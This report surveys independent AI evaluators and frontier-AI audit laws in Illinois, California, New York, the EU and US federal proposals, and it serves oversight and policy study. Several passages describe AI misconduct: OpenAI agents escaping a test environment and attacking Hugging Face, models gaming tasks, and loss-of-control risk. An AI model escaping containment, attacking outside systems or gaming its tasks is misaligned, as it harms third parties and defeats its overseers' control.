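# Independent Third-Party Evaluators and Mandatory Audits of Frontier AI

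## What independent AI evaluators are and what they do

Independent AI evaluators are organisations outside the AI companies that test advanced AI models and check what the companies claim about them. These models are general-purpose systems, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude, that write text and computer code and can now carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train the most capable models are called frontier developers. Laws usually identify these companies by computing power and revenue. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to use ability, counting a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests.

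Developers test their own models, often at length. Brundage and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on that testing alone. Developers cannot foresee every risk in their models, and the need to ship a product puts pressure on their safety staff to narrow a test or sign it off early. An outsider with a different speciality may also think of a test that nobody inside the company has considered.

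### Testing a model, auditing a company, investigating an incident

People use "evaluation" and "audit" loosely. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, an article on California's new laws, treats evaluators as people who audit systems. The jobs differ enough that a statute has to specify which one it requires.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator gives the model questions or scenarios and studies the responses. For example, SecureBio, a nonprofit that specialises in biology, tested the biological capabilities of OpenAI's Astra model before its public release. SecureBio had four working days for the testing, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

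There are four common methods in AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute looks back on its first year of testing:

- Question sets, which software marks against rubrics that experts have written.
- Agent tests, in which the model gets tools and a task of many steps, such as finding a hidden "flag" inside a target computer system.
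- Red teaming, in which experts spend time with the model and try to draw harmful help out of it.
- Uplift studies, which compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

An audit checks a company's claims and conduct against a stated standard or law, and it may or may not include testing a model. Suppose a developer has promised to complete a safety review before its own engineers start using a new model. An auditor would ask for the date of the review, the name of whoever signed it and the access logs, and compare them, without needing to test the model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described this kind of work when he wrote that outsiders can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).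 SecureBio did something close to an audit when it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which is a developer's written argument about the risk its models pose and why its safeguards suffice.

Independent evaluators can investigate AI incidents after they happen. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that act over many steps without a person directing each one) escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source models. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, then studied how the agents had behaved over several days, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR proposes investigating such incidents by reading the agents' transcripts, interviewing employees and looking for training conditions that might have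 encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

None of these can replace another. A model can pass every test while its developer breaks its promises about security, and a developer can follow its written procedures exactly and still release a dangerous model because the procedures were poor. Brundage and colleagues use "assessment" as the umbrella term and "evaluation" for the measurement of organisations as well as models, so a drafter who borrows their wording also adopts that wider meaning of "evaluation".

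### First, second and third parties

In first-party assessment, a developer tests itself. In second-party assessment, the tester has a direct interest in the product as its user, such as a bank that tries a model before buying it. A third-party evaluator is a separate organisation, not owned by the developer, that tests a model or assesses the developer's safety practices.

The definition above would let a rival serve as a developer's third-party evaluator, as long as neither company owns the other. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that each company relaxed some external safeguards so that the other could test properly, and that Anthropic found two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, at least as well aligned as its own. A law meant to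 exclude rivals has to do so explicitly.

A third-party evaluator is not necessarily independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) calls an evaluation independent when evaluators can choose their methods, interpret the results and publish without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers and model access. The paper adds that evaluators must be able to run and repeat the tests, and to sustain their work over time. Its example is Kenya's AI Safety Institute, which took part in an international joint test of AI agents in 2025. Kenyan researchers wrote tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model itself. The Kenyan staff co-authored the results, but there is no evidence that they could have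 reproduced them.

### Which model, and how hard the tester tried

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training, and a result for one checkpoint may not hold for a later one. Many developers also deploy a model internally, putting it to work inside the company, often before the public sees it. A test just before public release comes too late for anything that happens during internal deployment, such as the attack on Hugging Face by internal agents.

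Elicitation is the prompting, tools, extra training and computing effort that a tester uses to get the best performance from a model. AISI's methods include rewording prompts, adjusting the model's settings, fine-tuning it (a short round of further training on a particular kind of task), bypassing its safeguards, and building software around it (often called a harness) to provide, for instance, internet access. A low score can occur because the model lacks the ability or because the tester did not bring it out, and a reader cannot tell which from the score alone. AISI wrote that it had "a long way to go" before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a determined user could.

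An emergent capability is one that appears in a new model although nobody designed it or predicted it from earlier models. Such capabilities are especially hard to test for because most tests start with a guess about what to look for.

### The organisations

The field is small, and its members differ in legal form and in what they are good at.

| Organisation | Form | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Nonprofit | What models can do on their own over long tasks; incident investigations |
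| Transluce | Nonprofit | Tools and methods for examining how models behave |
| SecureBio | Nonprofit | Biological capabilities and safeguards |
| Redwood Research | Nonprofit | Risks from people losing control of AI systems |
| Apollo Research | Unsettled in press accounts (see below) | Deceptive behaviour in models |
| Vals AI | Company | Benchmarks on professional work such as law and finance |
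| Irregular | Company | Hacking ability and the security of AI systems |
| Goodfire | Company | Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings |
| Faculty | Company, Accenture's specialist AI business | Model evaluations and adversarial testing |
| AI Security Institute (AISI) | UK government body | Misuse, autonomy, effects on society, strength of safeguards |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | US government body | Testing before release, with a focus on national security |

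Apollo's row needs a caution because Apollo may not be a nonprofit. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) lists it with METR and Transluce among evaluators that "mostly operate as nonprofits", but doesn't specify Apollo's own status. Anyone writing nonprofit status into an eligibility rule should check a company register rather than rely on a news story.

Nonprofits do much of the evaluation work that the public hears about. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. The forum's name appears on AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations. SecureBio's figure of four days comes from a disclosure under that standard.

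The commercial firms bring staff, experience with large contracts, and customers. Accenture, whose Faculty business is set to evaluate Anthropic's models and practices, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic. Many people in the field have strong views on whether a company in that position should be chosen as an evaluator.

State institutes can use secret information about threats, which matters when testing concerns weapons or attacks on infrastructure. Both institutes in the table were originally called "AI Safety Institutes", and the British one changed its name in February 2025. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems before release, which developers then fixed. This is some of the better evidence that outside testing changes what reaches the public, though it doesn't cover problems the testers missed.

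### From an informal pilot to a pledge

Beth Barnes, a researcher at OpenAI, left the company in the summer of 2022. According to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, she thought a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, and she expected to argue for safety more effectively from outside. Her project began as ARC Evals, part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC), and became a separate organisation, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), in December 2023.

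ARC Evals became known for its tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI gave ARC several early versions of the model but not the final one, and did not let ARC fine-tune any of them. OpenAI disclosed these limits in its system card, the document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its behaviour and risks. The final version could handle longer inputs and solved problems better, and weaknesses in both areas had been among the factors limiting the earlier versions. OpenAI concluded that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the final model itself before anyone could reach "a reliable judgment of the risky emergent capabilities" of GPT-4.

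Many readers nonetheless took the exercise for an audit. METR later wrote on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude. The tests were informal pilots or research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, and METR had neither a right nor a duty to share its findings outside the companies. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would inform the decision to release the models. METR said its priority was developing the science of evaluation so that others, including governments, could use the resulting methods.

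Governments had meanwhile begun to build their own capacity to test AI models. The UK AI Safety Institute (AISI) says its testing team started in November 2023, and within a year it was testing models before release. AISI still thought the science was too new for an evaluator to certify that a system is safe.

Over the same period, capability tests became the main argument for releasing a model. If a model could not do anything dangerous, the reasoning went, then releasing it was safe. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* described in January 2025 how that argument was weakening. Lab-Bench, a set of biology laboratory questions, came out in July 2024, and by September an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about finding errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts. Once models can do the dangerous thing, the developer has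 to argue that its safeguards will stop them, and an outsider needs much more access to the company to check that argument. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that frontier models posed "very real risks to cybersecurity".

The Hugging Face attack followed in July, and on 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to taking in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. They would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as the finished model. He named METR as an example of such an organisation, and pointed to bank supervision, where officials sometimes work alongside a bank's own staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reports that the pledge included a right to publish without Anthropic's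 editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the access, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator within days, and that METR also had staff inside the company by mid-October. On paper, this is a large change from 2023, when METR could not disclose its findings without a developer's permission. But the arrangement was voluntary, and the developers chose whom to let in.

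### What an order to evaluate cannot supply

A legislature can require a developer to have its models evaluated, but the requirement does not supply people who can do the work or a method that can find what nobody is looking for.

Complaints about a shortage of qualified evaluators are not new. In a June 2023 submission to a US government agency, Anthropic (2023) asked for third-party auditors who were "technically literate" and warned that some would need deep experience of machine learning. Most people with that experience work for AI companies or used to. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that evaluators with real expertise will probably have crossed paths with the people they assess. METR has struggled to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard. A broad mandate would worsen the shortage, since guidelines for policymakers by Matt O'Shaughnessy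 of the Center for Democracy and Technology and his colleagues call for expertise in privacy, mental health, cybersecurity, bias and physical safety. A legal duty could help over time, although training a specialist takes longer than passing a bill. METR listed government mandates for access among the factors that would decide whether it expanded.

The shortage of testing methods is harder to fix with money. AISI maps specific pathways to harm, such as how a model might help someone attack a power grid, and tests the abilities each pathway requires. This makes the results meaningful, but abilities outside the mapped pathways may go untested. AISI partly addresses this with open-ended red teaming, in which a tester gives the model a broad goal such as "make a lot of money" and watches how far it gets. But red teaming takes a lot of expert time, so it covers fewer areas than automated testing,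 and AISI usually runs each scenario only once.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is also difficult to be sure a finding applies to a model outside the settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, expects the problem to grow as evaluators move from single models to groups of interacting agents, because every added part is another source of variation. Yet both Mallen and Stosz see value in the tests. Stosz ranks them among the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. Researchers had already thought to ask whether models that game a task are pursuing some much longer-term aim, and Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do it for the sake of the task itself.

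## What current laws and pledges require

Three US states, California, New York and Illinois, have passed laws aimed at frontier developers. Only Illinois requires an outside auditor, who checks whether the company has obeyed the statute. None of the three requires developers to have outsiders test a model before releasing it. The European Union comes closer, because companies that sign its voluntary code agree to have outsiders test their riskiest models, with two large exceptions.

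A pre-deployment test ends before customers get the model, while a compliance audit reviews a past period. Suppose a developer releases a model in February and has its yearly audit in December. The auditor may find that the developer skipped a step in February, but by then people will have been using the model for ten months.

### Illinois: a yearly audit of compliance

Illinois passed its law, SB 315, quickly once work on it resumed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that the bill had been idle for more than a year when its sponsor filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed it 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a California bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6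 July, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor. These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The count of operations includes fine-tuning as well as the original training run.

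From 1 January 2028, each of these companies must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the Act. A company that becomes large after that date has 90 days before the duty applies. Section 10 contains most of the Act's safety duties. A large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, secures unreleased models and manages the risks of internal use;
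- publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new or substantially modified model;
- send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or about its compliance with the framework.

"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

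Section 10(d) of the Act requires "an independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section", but doesn't require the auditor to test a model. It is therefore misleading for the law firm DLA Piper (2026) to call the Act the first state law to require third-party audits of AI models. The auditor has a right to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the Act doesn't mention access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that checking a claim about a model requires running it, and the developer could reply that its test records are enough.

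The audit also covers only part of the Act. The duty to report safety incidents is in Section 15 and the whistleblower protections are in Section 20, so the audit does not directly cover either. The auditor considers incidents only through the framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to them.

Outside testing can still become binding in Illinois if a developer promises it. The developer's framework must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. If the framework says an outsider will test every new model before release, the auditor must check whether that happened, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it did not. A developer that promises outside testing "where appropriate" commits to very little. A developer can also withdraw a firm promise by changing its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification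 within 30 days.

In its transparency report, a large developer must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which third-party evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

#### The auditor and the report

The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether, for example, a joint business venture between the two would count.

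Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards, but frontier AI safety has only early, voluntary ones, such as AEF-1, so the first auditors will have a lot of freedom to decide what an audit involves.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied and describe any material deviations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, and disclose the audit's methods, the information reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. A lead auditor signs the report.

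Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. State officials can ask for access to the report, but the developer may still keep the redactions. The Act also exempts any unredacted audit reports the state holds from freedom of information requests. The legislature apparently expected the state to hold some, but the Act does not require developers to provide them.

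#### Penalties, registration and a federal substitute

Only the Attorney General can enforce these duties in court. The maximum civil penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. A developer can incur a penalty for failing to have an audit, making false statements or not following its own framework. An audit with bad findings has no automatic consequence, although it would give the Attorney General evidence and inform the public. The Act does not let the auditor or the state delay a release because of an audit's findings.

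The Act's one condition on deployment is a registration requirement. From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. A drafter who wanted to require an outside test before release could model the wording on this section, which makes deployment unlawful until a document is on file.

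Future federal rules could replace the Illinois duties. Section 17 lets a developer instead comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as substantially equivalent. The federal rule would have to require independent audits of both the developer's risk assessments and its incident reporting, although Illinois's own audit covers incident reporting only indirectly.

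### California and New York: disclosure without an audit

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies from 1 January 2027. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares them with the Illinois law and finds that most duties are the same. All three states use the thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $500 million, require large developers to publish a framework, and require transparency reports.

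The state laws differ mainly in reporting and penalties. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. The maximum penalty is $1 million in California, while New York's rises to $3 million for repeat violations. New York also requires developers to register and to renew their registration every two years.

Neither California nor New York requires an independent audit. Both states require developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, which Latham & Watkins calls "a self-described policy commitment". Each state can hold developers to what they have published, but it has no outside auditor's report to compare with their account.

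The two law firms' summaries conflict on New York's thresholds. Levi and colleagues report that New York counts only models that cost more than $100 million in computing and defines a catastrophe as harm to 100 people rather than 50. Those figures match the bill the legislature passed in June 2025. The state later amended the law to bring it closer to California's, so Latham's account is probably current.

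#### The audits that California removed

An earlier draft of SB 53 was much closer to the Illinois law than the version that passed. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would have had access to any materials reasonably necessary to check whether the developer was following its own safety protocol, and the results would have gone to the Attorney General. This was also a compliance audit, so the draft would not have required a test before release.

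Other California bills also lost their audit requirements. SB 243, on companion chatbots, lost a requirement for regular third-party audits before it became law in 2025. SB 503, on bias in healthcare AI, lost its audit clause. AB 1064, on children's use of companion chatbots, had an audit requirement in an earlier version, and Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill. By July 2026, after two years of attempts, California had not enacted any independent audit requirement for AI.

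The committee's explanation is that the state had no framework for deciding who may audit, what standards auditors apply and how to hold them accountable. It drew this from a letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, which described the AI auditing field as "virtually non-existent" and argued that auditors need professional standards and consequences for misconduct. The argument is reasonable, but the groups made it while opposing AB 1405, a bill on AI auditors, and their members would have been among the companies paying for audits.

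### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026 California enacted SB 813, which creates a state designation for "independent verification organisations", and AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors.

The legislature dropped two successive designs for SB 813. In the early draft recorded in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the Attorney General would have designated private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission, which would write one standard for minimum legal compliance and a more demanding one for safety.

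Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria and application process for designating these organisations. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model, employs people with enough technical expertise, and manages its conflicts of interest. An organisation may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, but not payment that depends on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an organisation for reasons including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and poor cybersecurity.

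The law does not require anyone to use these organisations. Under section 8898.4, it cannot be read to require hiring one or undergoing an audit "as a condition of developing, deploying, or operating" an AI system. A designated organisation reports annually to the agency and the legislature on its own methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require it to report its findings about any developer.

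The final definition of an audit is also narrower. The June draft included audits of an AI system or model, and assessments of one against the demanding safety standard. The enacted version defines an audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, or systems" necessary for compliance with state law. An organisation needs expertise in model risk to get the designation, but the audits the law defines assess company controls.

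Developers have some reason to volunteer for audits. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was done under one of the standards the law identifies is relevant but not conclusive evidence. The early draft offered a much stronger benefit, a presumption of reasonable care.

AB 1405 covers AI auditors more generally. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that the bill sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. One version of the bill, recorded by CalMatters, bars an auditor from negotiating for or accepting a job with the audited company during the audit, and from retaliating against employees who report certain kinds of wrongdoing. The agency can investigate a violation, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

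California's designation criteria are due on the day the Illinois audit duty begins, so the first Illinois auditors may start work before California has designated anyone. The Illinois law does not require them to have a California designation. 2028 looks like the earliest year a US state will require audits of frontier developers, although Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit".

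### The European Union: testing by the developer, with outside testers under a code

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can add other models to the category.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider, usually the developer, to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing such as red teaming. The provider must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It can do all the testing itself. A recital, which explains the law but creates no duties, allows testing before a model first goes on the market to be "internal or independent external testing".

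The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, contains further commitments. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, while those that don't must show compliance some other way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Signatories to that chapter agree to have qualified independent external evaluators test a model, in addition to their own testing. The evaluators need expertise in the particular risk and suitable information security. Their tests contribute to the risk assessment that a signatory completes before placing a model on the EU market. Of the rules now in effect, this one comes closest to requiring an outside test before release, but the two exceptions weaken it.

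A developer doesn't need an outside evaluation when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through a full assessment. This saves effort on minor updates. But the developer judges the similarity, partly from known benchmarks and known differences between the models. If the new model has an unpredicted capability, the developer could wrongly conclude that it's similarly safe and skip the outside test that might have found the capability.

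A signatory can also go ahead without outside evaluators if it has searched for qualified ones and found none. The Code gives a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of a sufficient search. A signatory that goes ahead this way must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible when evaluators are scarce, but it weakens the commitment as the shortage gets worse.

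Signatories send the detailed results to the Commission's AI Office in a report on the model. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the public may see much less than under the Illinois audit rules.

The Commission can also evaluate a model itself. Article 92 allows this when the documents a provider has supplied are not enough to judge compliance, or when the Commission needs to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from its panel of independent scientists. It may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation and can demand access to the model, including its source code. These powers became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These evaluations are not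 routine, and developers don't need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

### Proposals for stronger duties

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would take the Illinois approach further. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would establish CAISI in law and have it license independent verification organisations. A large frontier developer would have to hire one twice a year and give it access to unredacted materials, staff and records.

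The verifier would check compliance, as in Illinois, but would also assess whether the developer's framework, governance and risk reduction were adequate. It would have to report a weak framework even if the developer had followed it perfectly, which an Illinois auditor need not do. CAISI would receive the results and could refer a case to the Attorney General or suspend a verifier's licence. The committee's outline includes no power to hold back a model until the verifier has finished.

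Congress has not passed the draft, though MLex reports that Trahan and others introduced a bipartisan federal bill in July. California's November 2026 report *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* also proposes licensed verifiers and testing throughout training and deployment. It raises the possibility of the state assigning verifiers to developers.

Anthropic has made two different proposals for third-party evaluation. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a computing threshold in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail. Under the policy framework that Anthropic published alongside the essay, the evaluator would examine the developer's models and publish a review of the developer's risk report, including any disagreement about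 the level of risk. A law based only on the framework's passage on independent evaluation would require this review but would not give the government the power to block or reverse a release.

### Federal review and the White House accord

The US government's pre-release review of AI models is voluntary, and its benchmarks are classified. An executive order of June 2026 told officials to develop these benchmarks to measure models' cyber capabilities and to use them to decide when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Morgan Lewis' *Executive order promotes public private cooperation on AI innovation and security* (2026) explains that the order also set up a voluntary framework for developers to engage with the government about models still in development. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that President Trump delayed a draft with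 a 90-day review window after industry objected, and that the signed order allows 30 days.

The administration finished the framework in August and decided not to publish it. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. In September, a coalition asked for its release in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), arguing that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own rules. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what the government tests for or what it does with a worrying result. Illinois also could not easily assess whether the framework meets the state's conditions for a federal substitute.

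The government has already taken models off the market without a statute that defines the test or the standard they must meet. In June 2026 it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and forced their removal from public access, according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, signed an accord at the White House on what the President calls "super intelligence". The accord includes commitments on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

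The signatories met administration officials on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House statement. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety", and to announce how it will introduce its internal controls. By 31 January 2027, the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls. They "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by the same date to review compliance, weaker wording than they used for the auditor.

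Each company is supposed to have an auditor a month before the minimum standards are due, so the auditor may start work before there are agreed standards to audit against. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026), a Brazilian report on the same statement, adds that the companies stressed the need to develop standards for auditing their controls. They plan to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would give the companies a large part in deciding what their auditors check.

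The published commitments also don't prohibit financial ties between auditor and developer, require publication of the auditor's findings, or make a company wait for its auditor before releasing a model. However, the accord calls for external auditors a year before Illinois does, and its auditors are supposed to monitor the safety of models, which the Illinois audit does not require.

### The instruments compared

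| Instrument | Who is covered | What outsiders examine | When | Who does the work | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Compliance with Section 10, including internal controls | Yearly from 2028 | Auditor hired by the developer, with no financial interest either way | Public and state, with redactions | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
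| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Nothing required | No audit date | Developer describes its own use of third parties | Public sees the developer's own reports | Up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, with extra duties for large ones | Nothing required | No audit date | Developer describes its own use of third parties | Public sees the developer's own reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
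| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | AI auditors and verification organisations | Company controls, if a company chooses an audit | Designation criteria due by 2028 | Registered auditors or designated organisations | State sees verifiers' yearly reports on their own methods | Loss of designation or registration |
| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk | The model, if the Commission decides to evaluate it | Any time the legal grounds exist | Commission or its appointed experts | Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; possible withdrawal |
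| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign | The model, with two exceptions | Before the model goes on the EU market | Qualified external evaluators | AI Office; sometimes a public summary | None of its own; the AI Act's fines still apply |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Large frontier developers | Compliance and the adequacy of safeguards | Twice a year | Federally licensed verifier | CAISI; the public sees aggregate findings | Referral to the Attorney General |
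| June 2026 executive order | Developers that volunteer | The model, including its cyber capabilities | 30-day review window | Federal government | Framework unpublished | None for declining to take part |
| White House accord | Six signatories | Model safety and internal controls | Auditor due by 31 December 2026 | External auditor hired by the company | No duty to publish | None |

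## Deciding which models are evaluated and at what stage

A law that requires outside evaluation needs to specify which facts about a model or its developer trigger the duty, and when the evaluation happens between the start of training and public use. The US state laws define the trigger precisely but leave the timing open, since none of them requires a test before release.

### Choosing a trigger

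Legislators mostly use training compute, the number of operations computers perform to train a model, to decide which models a law covers. A developer can estimate this number before training starts, so it knows in advance whether the law will apply. Brundage and colleagues accept that compute, revenue and spending are easier to administer than a measure of ability, but warn that all three are only proxies for what a model can do.

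Compute has become a worse proxy. Early rules counted the compute used in pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns from a huge body of text. Reinforcement learning, a later phase of training that rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, has since become more important, and so has test-time compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on an answer. A statute can include reinforcement learning in its count, as Illinois does by counting training after the original run. It can't include test-time compute in the same way, because users can use more of it long after training has ended.

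A compute threshold can also miss a small model that gets its abilities from a large one. Training a small model on a large model's answers, a technique known as distillation, takes far fewer operations than training the large model did. If the law counts only the small model's own training, the model may fall below the threshold even though it has learned a dangerous skill. A drafter could add the large model's operations to the count, or cover every model derived from a covered one, but either rule would bring in many harmless models. Brundage and colleagues suggest addressing this kind of error by letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions.

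Revenue thresholds exempt small companies, some of which might cancel a product if they had to pay for even a light audit. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a new company can train a powerful model with investors' money and sell nothing. Illinois requires audits only of developers that exceed both its compute and revenue thresholds, so this company would be exempt regardless of what its model could do.

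A capability threshold is based directly on what a model can do, so somebody, usually the developer, has to test the model to find out whether the law requires a test. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models that are approaching or have reached dangerous levels of capability. Giving these models priority is a sensible way to ration scarce evaluators, but it has the same weakness as the EU Code's exception for similar models, because the developer may overlook an emergent capability.

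General benchmarks can also miss specialised systems. A model trained on certain scientific data might be dangerous in one field and score badly on everything else. Brundage and colleagues would therefore set one threshold for general ability and others for particular risks, and meeting any one of them would be enough for a model to be evaluated.

None of these triggers deals well with a model that improves after release. UK AISI suggests testing again when the developer makes a significant change, such as connecting the model to web search, letting it take longer inputs or allowing customers to fine-tune it, and when outside developments make the model more capable. Outside developments are hard to write into law because the developer may have changed nothing, as when someone else publishes software that turns an old chatbot into a capable agent. A drafter could make a state institute responsible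 for noticing such developments, or give every evaluation an expiry date. Brundage and colleagues propose that audit findings include the conditions they depend on and lapse when those conditions no longer hold. They also point to an early tool, stampr-AI, which checks models through their public interfaces for signs that a developer has altered them. This would make regulators less dependent on developers to report their own changes.

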